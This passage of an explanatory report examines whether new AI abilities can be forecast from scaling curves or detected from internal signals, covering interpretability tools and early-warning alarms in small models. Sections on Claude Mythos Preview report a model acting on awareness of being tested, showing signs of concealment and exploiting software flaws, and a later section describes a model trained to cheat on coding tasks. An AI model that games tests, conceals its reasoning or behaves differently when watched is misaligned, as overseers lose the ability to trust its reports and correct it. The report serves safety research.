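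Ruan and colleagues also made forecasts beyond the usual tests. They used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's score as an agent (a model that carries out a task over many actions). They also used weak models to predict how much step-by-step prompting would raise stronger models' scores on GSM8K. So once people knew about the technique, they could predict fairly well how much it would help later models, but they could not have discovered it from the curve.

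Ruan and colleagues also guarded against hindsight by publishing their fitted curves in May 2024 and checking them that September against 20 newer models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. They report that the curves held up well. Their method extrapolates furthest of the three, but it needs the new model's scores on standard tests, so the model must already be trained. A forecast made before training would also have to predict those scores from the planned compute, using earlier models of the same family. The method is still useful after training, when a cheap set of tests might show that an expensive or hazardous one is worth running.

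Fitting the curve also requires some models that have begun to improve at the target task. Ruan and colleagues often needed only models slightly above chance, but if every model is at chance, the scores don't show where the rise begins. On the arithmetic tasks, so many small models were already near perfect that they had to exclude more of them to make the forecast a real test.

### How often the fits hold

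All three methods assume that performance follows an orderly curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) tested this assumption in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, using 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 tasks (39 per cent) showed a close linear fit between pretraining loss and task score, after a simple transformation to straighten the expected curve. On the others, the score was noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse as the loss improved, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

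The result can also depend on choices that seem harmless. To compare models trained on different text, researchers must measure the models' loss on a common sample. Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of training text on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. One set looked better when they measured loss on web text, and the other looked better when they measured it on computer code. They also compared two research projects that had used ten of the same tasks, and found that the trends differed on three of them. Results on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the other, which offered a different number of answer choices.

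The 39 per cent figure comes from one collection of models and one family of curves, so it is not a general success rate for forecasting. Ruan and colleagues fit S-shaped curves to the kind of task on which scores suddenly shot up, and Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may overcome the problem. Their finding still means that a forecaster needs to show that a particular task follows a curve before extrapolating it. For a dangerous ability that no model has yet shown, the forecaster has data only from the flat part of the curve.

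### Identical models that turn out differently

Chance is a more basic difficulty. A network starts training with random numbers, and the order of its training text is usually random too. The random seed is the number that fixes both. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues, compared models that differed only in their seed. The researchers trained many small models on addition and tested them on longer sums than those in the training text. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, with few in between.

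This gives another explanation for sudden jumps. Researchers normally train one model of each size. If the smaller model happens to land in the low group and the next one in the high group, the graph shows a jump, but a different pair of seeds would have produced a gentle slope. Zhao and colleagues could produce either graph by choosing the seeds.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found the same split in Pythia, a set of public language models with ten training runs at each size. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs learned to do this at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, which the researchers attribute to larger models learning the necessary attention patterns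 more easily.

Baherwani and colleagues also tracked the probability that a model gave to the correct next token, which is the kind of smooth measure Schaeffer and colleagues recommend. Within a single training run, this probability stayed very low and then rose abruptly between one checkpoint and the next. The two findings are compatible because Schaeffer and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes on many questions, whereas Baherwani and colleagues followed one question through training. A smooth trend across models therefore does not guarantee a gradual change in the one model a developer is training.

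If six out of ten runs at some size would learn a task, the forecast should be a 60 per cent chance that a new run will learn it. A forecast that the model will answer 60 per cent of the questions correctly would be wrong for all ten. A developer who can afford only one large run will see only one of the possible outcomes. The runs in these studies were small, and larger models learned the tasks more reliably, so chance may matter less for abilities that a model is easily large enough to learn. It should matter most near the threshold, where a forecast is most useful.

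In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict the outcome of each training run separately. Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings but different seeds, and recorded when each formed the early-layer head that tracks the previous token, the first half of the copying mechanism described earlier. The runs formed this head in almost exactly the same order as they learned to copy (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match). This typically gave 975 steps' warning, about 15 per cent of training. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning. The study is a single-author preprint and covers only small models and abilities whose precursors researchers already know. Its method also depends on internal signals, which a later section covers.

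### How forecasting has fared since

Later work has supported forecasts of the loss more than forecasts of abilities. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* had treated the loss as the predictable part, but others have found that forecasts of the loss also fail when the models are small. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the trouble to tuning, the choice of settings such as how strongly each training step changes the weights. They trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, no usable curve appeared. With 64 the curve was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Some past failures may therefore reflect badly tuned small models. The researchers still warn that extrapolation compounds small errors, and they recommend small experiments more for understanding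 how a design behaves than for exact numbers.

They also rely on a finding by other researchers that models with the same loss have the same abilities, as long as the training text stays the same. If this holds widely, predicting a model's loss is a large part of predicting its abilities. But developers change the training text between generations, partly to get more ability out of the same compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method that handles such changes by predicting the loss on one body of text from the loss on another. It extrapolates to about twenty times the training compute, much further than the fine-tuning method, but the forecaster still has to convert the predicted loss into success at a task.

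*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in fits across public models, training on the tasks in a test can make scores look more predictable than they are, and mixes up the effect of compute with the effect of a model's date. Models with similar compute can also score very differently after post-training. The paper therefore estimates the score that the best post-trained models reach at a given level of compute, rather than the score of any particular model. This is arguably the more useful estimate for safety, because a dangerous ability matters as soon as one developer's post-training brings it out.

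The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that researchers cannot yet tell whether new methods will make emergence easier to forecast, and that they disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are.

### What a forecaster needs beforehand

A forecaster needs a named task, a test for it, and earlier models comparable to the next one. Karnofsky's list of dangerous abilities names tasks, but the test and the comparable models are harder to get. To forecast the ability to guide a novice through producing a biological weapon, PassUntil would need an automatic way to mark tens of thousands of attempts. The fine-tuning method would need models trained on a few hundred worked examples. A fit across public models would need some that already do slightly better than chance, by which point the rise has begun. Karnofsky's harmless substitute tasks would make this easier, but the forecast would then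 depend on how closely the substitute matches the dangerous task.

Finding comparable models to forecast from is a problem mainly for outsiders. A developer can train a series of small models on the same text as the large one and save checkpoints from each, whereas outsiders have to combine models whose training text they usually do not know. Even a developer's forecast from pretraining does not include what post-training and better tools will add.

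No method of this kind can forecast an ability that nobody has thought of. Until someone tried step-by-step prompting, for example, there were no scores for it and so no curve to extend.

A forecast that reaches only to four times the compute would not bridge the gap between GPT-3's two largest models, which differ thirteenfold in size. This limit matters less if the developer makes the forecast during training, because a single run passes through every level of compute up to its total. Snell and colleagues found that checkpoints from one run work as well for their purpose as separate models. About a quarter of the way through pretraining, a developer might therefore be able to forecast whether the model will cross the threshold on a task like GSM8K or MMLU by the end of the run. If pretraining takes months, that would leave weeks to prepare, provided the developer chose the task and wrote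 the test before the run began.

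## Why does training not tell developers what a model has learned?

Developers can forecast a model's performance only on tasks they chose in advance. To find other abilities, they might look at the records of training, including the saved weights. In principle the weights determine everything the model can do on its own, but nobody can list its abilities by inspecting them.

### What "no blueprint" means

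In ordinary software, programmers write each function. In Amodei's example, if a delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, a programmer wrote the code for tipping and another programmer can find it. Nobody wrote such code for a language model's abilities. Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant. The gardener chooses the species, water, sunlight and trellis, which determine roughly where the plant grows but not its exact shape.

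Training adjusts a model's weights without labelling what they do. At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of text and calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average error on that batch. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. The calculation adds up the effects of all the tokens in the batch, so one adjustment may improve the model's French, arithmetic and recipes together, and the algorithm doesn't record which of these improved. After many thousands of steps, the weights may contain a working mechanism for addition, but no single step created it and nothing marks where it is.

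Developers have some idea of what a model is learning, because they choose the training data and, in much of post-training, the tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. If the task is fixing software bugs, developers can see directly from a rising success rate that the model is getting better at it. The success rate doesn't measure what else has improved. A model that gets better at repairing flaws might also get better at exploiting them, and developers would have to test for that separately, though the choice of tasks is a good guide to where to test.

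Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's published report on that model's abilities and risks, says that early indications in training suggested the model would have very strong general capabilities. Anthropic was worried enough to review an early version for 24 hours before staff could use it widely. The early indications were correct but not specific, and the company learned from testing that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

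Training data can also explain a behaviour after it has appeared. Anthropic traced some of the model's unwanted actions to post-training examples that had reinforced them, in some cases just by searching the data for the same commands or phrases. It had much less success tracing them to particular changes inside the network. Such a search works only once someone has seen the behaviour, because until then nobody knows which phrase to look for.

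### Why the average loss is a poor alarm

As the earlier example of rare sums showed, learning a single skill hardly changes the average loss. Developers also cannot tell from the average which skill the model has learned. Suppose a skill matters on one token in 100,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens by 3 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The average then falls by 0.00003 nats. If one token in 20 is a comma, cutting the loss on commas by 0.0006 nats would lower the average by the same amount. Even a developer who could measure so small a fall would not know whether the model had learned a new skill or become slightly better at punctuation.

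*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds a theory on this kind of averaging. The theory assumes that a model learns separate pieces, called quanta, starting with those that are useful most often. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill, and a model either has it or does not. The k-th piece helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant, so each piece helps less often than the one before. If every piece cuts the loss by the same amount where it helps, the removable loss remaining after n pieces is roughly proportional to n^−α. This curve is smooth even though the model learns each piece all at once.

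The loss followed such a curve, with α at about 0.083, for all but the largest of the seven Pythia models measured. If the theory were exactly right, doubling a model's number of skills would remove only about 6 per cent of the removable loss (2^−0.083 is about 0.94), and a developer watching the curve would see a slight dip.

To test their account of the averaging, Michaud and colleagues made an artificial task in which they knew every skill. It consisted of 500 puzzles, some far more common than others. In each puzzle, the network received a string of 100 ones and zeros and had to predict whether three particular positions held an odd or an even number of ones. The loss on any one puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average loss over all the puzzles fell smoothly.

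Michaud and colleagues found a less clear pattern in real text, where they recorded the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes, perhaps because most tokens draw on several skills. They had only one training run per size, so chance could have produced some of the abrupt drops. They also acknowledge that the underlying learning may be gradual, and say their assumption that models learn in separate pieces is probably their riskiest. Whether a rare skill forms abruptly or gradually, it changes the average loss by the same tiny amount, so the loss would be a poor warning sign.

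Another weakness of the average is that it mostly measures what a model still fails to predict. In the same measurements, tokens that the models already predicted almost perfectly were by far the most common, but they contributed very little to the average. Most of it came from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, meaning that the model had given the right answer a probability between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000.

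A developer can avoid the averaging by recording the loss separately for different kinds of text. A fall of 3 nats would be obvious in the loss on arithmetic alone. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting a skill by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. Both methods require someone to name the skill first. The forecast would also need a better theory of when models learn skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory behind the forecast accurately predicts how the loss falls as models gain parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls as training continues. A developer who used it to predict when a skill would appear during training would tend to expect the skill too late.

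### What researchers can read inside a large model

If the loss doesn't show what a model has learned, a developer can look inside the network. Interpretability researchers mostly study activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input.

The simplest tool is the linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but Kendiukhov (2025) points out in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes. For example, they save the activations of one component while the model reads about the Eiffel Tower, then paste them into the same component while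 it reads about the Colosseum. If the model now places the Colosseum in Paris, that component helps determine the answer.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activations, represents those activations as combinations of a few patterns from a very large set. Researchers call these patterns features, and many match a recognisable concept. In April 2025 Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the features found would be at most about 3 per cent of the total.

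Researchers can also trace circuits, which are groups of features that act on one another. When a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps to produce "Austin". Amodei wrote that people had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that he expected a model to contain millions.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It identifies words that a model is disposed to use but has not written. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer, at that point in the text and later. They average the results over 1,000 texts, which gives a fixed way to translate the layer's activations at any point in a text into a ranked list of words.

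Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of that work, describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider", but the lens shows it partway through the processing. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, so the pattern was part of how the model reached its answer. According to Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

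Anthropic estimates that the patterns the lens reads hold a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of a model's internal activity. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then called the language French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so this considerable ability did not depend on the pattern that the lens could read.

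### What Anthropic found inside Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic applied several of these tools to early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. It picked out features that matched a list of concepts to watch for, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. It then sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged those in which one of these features reached a level of activity seen in only 1 per cent of a comparison set. An automated system grouped the flagged transcripts and dropped the uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about the concept. Staff reviewed the most worrying groups.

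In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete files as part of a code change, but a bug had left it without a tool for deleting. It emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution. While it did so, a feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Someone who read only the transcript would have seen a harmless workaround. Anthropic worried that rewarding such an episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

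The company also looked for signs that the model represented its situation as a test. It used an activation verbalizer, an earlier version of the model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct, 7.6 per cent of the model's turns had such signs and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. In most of the turns with signs, the model's text did not mention a test. In ordinary coding sessions, the verbalizer found signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns. When researchers suppressed the relevant activation patterns in an early version of the model, some kinds of misconduct became modestly more common, so the behaviour seen in tests depended partly on something the model's outputs seldom showed. The tools also detected signs of concealment in a few transcripts from early versions.

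These tools can miss things or mislead. The verbalizer's descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and its results matched only weakly with those of a linear probe for the same kind of test awareness. In one training episode, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10 per cent of tokens, but the sparse autoencoder had no active feature for a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. Failing to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

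An active feature can also be hard to interpret. Strengthening a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model less likely to act recklessly, often because it refused the task. The effects of individual features changed during post-training, so a developer can't assume that a warning sign identified in one checkpoint will mean the same in the next.

### From reading a model to listing its abilities

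All of these findings concern what a model represents while it processes a particular input, but a list of its abilities would have to cover what it could do with inputs that nobody has tried. If no prompt calls on a model's knowledge of chemistry, its activations may contain little sign of that knowledge. To find an unknown ability from activations, researchers need a prompt that calls on it, and evaluators already have difficulty choosing the right prompt.

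Even a complete catalogue of a model's features would not list its abilities. A model may have a feature for nerve agents because its training data included news reports about them, yet be unable to explain how to make one. An ability usually combines many features and mechanisms, and may also depend on the tools and time a user gives the model.

Michaud and colleagues came closest to producing an actual list of what a model has learned. They took 10,000 tokens that a model had predicted confidently and correctly, and calculated how small changes in the weights would affect the loss on each. If the same changes affect two tokens in the same way, the model probably uses the same mechanism to predict both, so they grouped the tokens by this similarity. Many of the groups made sense. One contained tokens that continued a sequence of numbers, although the numbers themselves differed.

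"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" applied its method for finding skills only to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters (leaving out those that convert tokens into numbers and back). GPT-3 is about 9,000 times as large. The method takes a lot of computation on larger models, and the paper describes it as neither very principled nor scalable. It can also find only skills used in the sample of 10,000 tokens. A skill that matters on one token in 100,000 would probably not occur in that sample.

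None of these methods lists the abilities of a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time). Anthropic used the internal tools on Claude Mythos Preview mainly to study the model's behaviour and its awareness of being tested. Anthropic relied mainly on tests, expert red-teaming and trials to judge what the model could do in biology, hacking and AI research.

### The optimists' reply

Amodei expects this gap to close. He hopes for a "brain scan" that would identify a wide range of problems in a model, and its overall cognitive strengths and weaknesses. In April 2025 he said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced models, within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also described an exercise in which one team secretly gave a model a flaw and several others tried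 to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

The Jacobian lens has since provided some support for this hope. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tasks, first with documents describing ways to cheat and then with reinforcement learning. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" ranked near the top of the lens's list as the answer began. The words often ranked there after training on the documents alone, before the model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. They almost never did in a comparison model without this training. The words appeared even on requests that offered nothing to cheat at, so traces of a behaviour can be visible without a prompt that calls for it.

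This was a favourable case, however, because the researchers knew what the training had put into the model and therefore which words to count. The documents were about cheating, so the words may partly reflect what the model had read. Cheating is also a tendency rather than an ability. The lens reads single tokens, and it is hard to think of one that would reveal that a model can plan a complicated cyberattack.

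Optimists can also point to Karnofsky's short list of dangerous abilities, since a developer could look for the internal signs of each one. This is a much smaller job than listing everything a model has learned, but researchers have to know what the signs look like. To train a probe for an ability, they normally compare activations from cases where a model has the ability with activations from cases where it does not. If no model has yet shown the ability, they have only the second kind. They could avoid this problem if a simpler change inside the network reliably came before the ability. Researchers have looked for such changes in small models.

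## Have internal signals announced an ability before it appeared?

### The two halves of copying

Copying, the example from the first section, depends on two attention heads. A previous-token head in an early layer records the preceding token at each position. An induction head in a later layer uses those records to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared.

Olsson and colleagues found that this mechanism formed abruptly in models with more than one layer. In large models the change came 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training and brought more than three-quarters of the benefit that a finished model gets from earlier text. The mechanism never formed in single-layer models, which have no later layer to do the searching.

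To test whether induction heads cause the improvement, Olsson and colleagues altered the network so that each head could match the current token against a blend of each earlier token and the one before it. Single-layer models then made the jump too, and deeper models made it sooner than usual. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all the benefit of earlier text. For large models, the evidence is only correlational. They note that the heads and the improvement could have a common cause, because networks may first learn to combine layers at this point, which could make many other mechanisms possible at the same time.

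Since the induction heads and the improvement arrived together, an earlier warning would have to come from something that forms before the complete mechanism.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, suggest why internal signs of an ability might precede it. When an ability depends on two attention heads, each is nearly useless until the other works, so training barely improves either at first. Once both exist in a rough form, improving one makes the other more useful, and both improve faster and faster. If that is right, weak versions of the heads should be growing slowly before the jump in performance. Researchers have found such growth in tasks simple enough to analyse completely.

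### Slow progress behind a flat curve

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied the odd-or-even puzzle that Michaud and colleagues later used in their work on average loss. The network has to learn from examples which three positions in a string of, say, 50 ones and zeros determine the answer. A network that has found two of them still does no better than chance, because the third can flip the answer. Its accuracy therefore stays flat for a long time and then rises sharply.

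Barak and colleagues found that even the first training steps on such puzzles push the weights for the relevant positions slightly differently from the rest. The difference is too small to affect the answers at first, but it accumulates. If training were instead a random search through the 19,600 ways to choose three positions from 50, a few runs would succeed early, but none of their million runs did. For one simplified network, they proved that almost all of the training time passes while the error rate is still at least 49 per cent.

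The researchers tracked this progress by measuring how far the most-changed weight had moved from its starting value. The distance grew steadily while accuracy was flat, and they could distinguish this growth from what happened when they trained on random answers, which gave the network nothing to learn. From this measurement, an observer could have told that the network was learning something, but not what it was learning.

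Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that small networks memorised all their training examples while scoring at chance on new ones. Long afterwards, with more training on the same examples, the networks began to get the new ones right. The researchers called this late change grokking.

Nanda and colleagues taught a small transformer to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 makes 7. They trained it repeatedly on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right, but it failed on the others until around the 10,000th pass through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent.

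The researchers examined the trained network's internals and worked out how it adds. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles, like turning a clock hand by one amount and then by another. It uses five circles, on which the hand goes round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as the number rises from 0 to 113. On a circle with k turns, the network gives each candidate answer c to the sum a + b a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The right answer gets the maximum score on every circle. A wrong answer may come close on one circle but scores poorly on others, so the right answer has the highest total.

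This gave the researchers two ways to look for the mechanism in earlier checkpoints. For the restricted loss, they kept only the part of the output that comes from the five circles and measured how well the network did. For the excluded loss, they removed that part and measured how well the network did on its training sums. If it did worse, it had been calculating those answers and not just memorising them.

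For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers, and neither measure showed any sign of the mechanism. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its results on new sums stayed poor, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall as the mechanism took shape. Results on new sums improved suddenly between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when the mechanism was already complete and the network was losing its memorised answers. Training penalised large weights, which favoured the mechanism because the memorised answers needed larger weights.

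The measures therefore began to move about 8,000 passes before the score did. Nobody could have used them as a warning, though, because the researchers had found the five circles by examining the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that researchers usually work in this order, deriving a measure from the completed mechanism and then applying it to earlier checkpoints.

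Nanda and colleagues also tracked two quantities that require less advance knowledge. The network's concentration on a few circles, whichever they were, rose sharply only when the score did. The total size of the weights fell smoothly during the hidden phase, but nobody could tell from this which ability was forming. The researchers acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would come, and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task.

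The long delay also depends on repeating a small set of examples. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on new five-digit sums at every step, it improved at the same time on sums it had seen and sums it hadn't. It still learned abruptly, one digit of the answer at a time, but one of the six jumps was not visible in the average loss because it overlapped with another.

### Watching for change of any kind

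Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tried a measure that requires no knowledge of the mechanism behind an ability. The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how much a model's performance depends on precise values of its weights. Some small changes to the weights raise the loss, and others make no difference. If the loss may rise by at most ε, the volume of nearby weight settings that qualify shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller, so halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ. A higher λ therefore means that performance depends more on precise weights. To estimate λ, the researchers nudge a checkpoint's weights at random and measure how much the loss rises.

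Researchers calculated λ throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters. λ levelled off briefly several times, and they used these plateaus to divide training into five stages. Then they checked what the model had learned in each stage. In the first it learned which tokens tend to follow which, and in the second it learned common phrases. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage. Induction heads formed in the fourth, when the model also learned to use earlier text. Runs with other random seeds divided in a similar way.

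The two halves of the copying mechanism formed one after the other, so a warning was possible. But λ alone did not provide one, because Hoogland and colleagues located the pauses by smoothing the whole curve after training had finished. Someone who had never heard of induction heads would also have learned from λ only that the model was changing in the fourth stage, not that it was learning to copy.

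Knowing the mechanism behind an ability greatly narrows the search for early signs of it. For a minimal copying task, Muşat and colleagues proved that training moves the weights in only 19 of the many possible directions, and found that three of these account for the appearance of the induction head. A researcher who knew those three directions could track only them.

### What the last checkpoint lacked

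Baherwani and colleagues looked for the internal change in models trained on ordinary text. They used the Pythia runs described in the section on forecasting, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs that learned to continue a repeated sequence did so at seemingly random points in training, even when the models were the same size.

For each successful run, the researchers compared the first checkpoint at which the model's most probable next token was correct with the checkpoint before it. As the later checkpoint processed a prompt, they recorded its attention patterns, the numbers that determine how much each position in the text draws on every other. They then imposed these patterns on the earlier checkpoint, one head at a time, to find out which heads mattered most. Imposing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together recovered most of the ability. One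 of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token, and another to the token that the model should copy. Before the ability appeared, both had spread their attention almost evenly over the text.

The procedure also worked for completing a word that had occurred earlier, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. In each case, the earlier checkpoint already had most of what the task required and lacked only the right attention pattern. Results on artificial tasks, where the researchers knew the correct pattern, suggested the same. On one task, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned the task in under 1,000 when the researchers biased its attention towards the correct pattern.

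This is good evidence about the cause of the jump, but the method could not have given advance warning. The imposed patterns came from the later checkpoint, so a developer who had only the earlier one could not have run the experiment. Pythia's public checkpoints are also 1,000 steps apart for most of training, which could hide a period of gradual growth.

A monitor would also have to watch the right heads, which vary with the prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues compared two copying prompts in the largest models, on average only 6 of the 16 most influential heads were the same, and in one run only 2 were. That is more overlap than chance would produce, but a monitor designed around one prompt might miss many of the heads that matter for another. All of the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the researchers leave open whether more sophisticated abilities arise in the same way.

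### An alarm scored as a forecast

Judging an alarm requires fixing a rule in advance, recording how long before the ability appears the alarm goes off, and counting false alarms. Howe did this for copying, in the study of 30 small transformers described in the section on forecasting. The previous-token head gave a median of 975 steps' warning. The best rule based on the loss gave only 50, so it was detecting the jump as it happened. Howe worked alone on one graphics card, but tested the claims unusually thoroughly.

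The models learned an artificial language in which some sequences repeat. The alarm went off when a first-layer head scored at least 0.10 on a measure of attention to the previous token. Howe counted the ability as present once a model predicted random sequences at least 2 nats better when they were repeated, in two consecutive tests. A 2-nat gain means the model gives the right token about seven times the probability. The runs reached this level between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In almost every case the alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps earlier, so Howe could forecast a 300-step window in which the ability should appear.

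To count false alarms, Howe needed training runs in which copying could not develop. Howe trained ten models on the same language with all repetition removed, which left no reason to learn copying, and five models with only one layer, which cannot support the mechanism. Howe then published the rule and tested it, unchanged, on two setups that had not been used to develop it.

| Setup | Median warning (steps) | Forecast windows that contained the actual time | False alarms when copying could not form |
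|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 975 | 15 of 15 (runs held back for checking) | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition | 1,012 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Language with different statistics | 988 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

These results are good, but they come from few runs. With no false alarms in 21 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent by the usual bound.

The number of steps between the alarm and the ability varied with the training settings, so a fixed gap could not be used to predict when the ability would appear. The gap more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) or the amount of data in each step. The alarm's timing was more consistent as a proportion of the steps taken to reach the ability. Over 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84 per cent of the way there, with a range of 74 to 90 per cent. After an alarm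 at step 5,000, Howe would therefore expect the ability at about step 5,950, with a margin of error from 5,550 to 6,800. Howe noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, but then fixed it as a rule and tested it at a new learning rate, where it held in all five runs. Howe cannot explain why the proportion should be 84 per cent.

Public models formed the parts in the same order. After about a billion tokens, Pythia models had a previous-token head but could not yet copy. By the next public checkpoint, they had an induction head and could copy. OLMo-2, a model from the research institute AllenAI, had a previous-token head at 1 billion tokens but showed no sign of copying. Howe found copying at the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion tokens. The previous-token head, unlike the induction head, therefore gives advance warning of copying, but the public checkpoints are too far apart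 to show how precise that warning is.

### A language built to fool the alarm

The simple alarm had worked partly because the language was artificial. The next token depended only on the current one, so a record of the token before the current one was useful only for copying. In the runs without repetition, the previous-token head never formed.

Howe then built a language in which the next token also depends on the previous one, so a previous-token head improves prediction even if nothing repeats. Howe trained ten models in which copying could not develop, and the simple alarm still went off in all ten, as Howe had predicted.

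Adding a second condition fixed the alarm. It went off only if the model, in the same test, also showed a slight improvement on repeated sequences, well below the level that counts as having the ability. On its own, this condition was unreliable and briefly gave a false alarm in two of the ten runs that did learn to copy. Together, the two conditions gave no false alarms in the ten runs where copying could not develop. They ranked the other ten in exactly the order in which they learned to copy, with a median warning of 1,900 steps.

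The combination works because the two conditions tend to fail for different reasons. A previous-token head may have formed for some other purpose. A slight gain on a task may be a passing fluctuation or come from a cruder method that the model later abandons. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* describes one such method, in which first-layer heads helped reduce the loss early in training but contributed almost nothing once the induction heads had formed. When the head and the slight gain appear together, the model has probably begun to use the head for copying.

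Ordinary writing is more like the second language than the first, because the last two words usually predict the next one better than the last word alone does. A developer who relied only on the previous-token head in a real language model should therefore expect false alarms. The combined alarm is safer, but it is not purely internal, because half of it is a behavioural test. That test can detect progress long before the model would pass an ordinary test of copying.

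Howe also used 466 training runs to try to build alarms for grokking, but several of the alarms failed. One gave 10,400 steps' notice with few false alarms, but lost its advantage when the training setup changed, because it relied on features that changed with the setup. In one set of arithmetic runs, no alarm could keep false alarms to 5 per cent, because runs that never learned the task appeared to make more progress than successful runs did before they succeeded. A signal that required no labelled examples of the task seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice, but it gave false alarms on new runs and was mostly detecting changes that Howe had made to the training. That result is a reason for caution about any general measure of change inside a network, including the geometrical one.

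### What an alarm for finding software flaws would require

Kendiukhov compares studying finished models to an autopsy, and hopes developers will instead monitor training for early signs of unsafe abilities and intervene before those abilities form. The closest anyone in this literature has come to such monitoring is for copying. Howe could build an alarm for it because other researchers had spent years studying the mechanism behind it, and states that most abilities of concern have no known precursor.

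Anthropic discovered by testing Claude Mythos Preview that the model could find exploitable flaws in software. In one common flaw, a program copies a user's input into a fixed space without checking that it fits. To spot this, a model has to track where the data came from, how much room there is, and whether the code compares the data's size with that room before copying it. To recognise this ability from the model's internals, researchers would need to find the parts of the network that do each of these jobs and show, by altering those parts, that the model depends on them. Other flaws, such as a missing check on who may read a file, might involve different parts.

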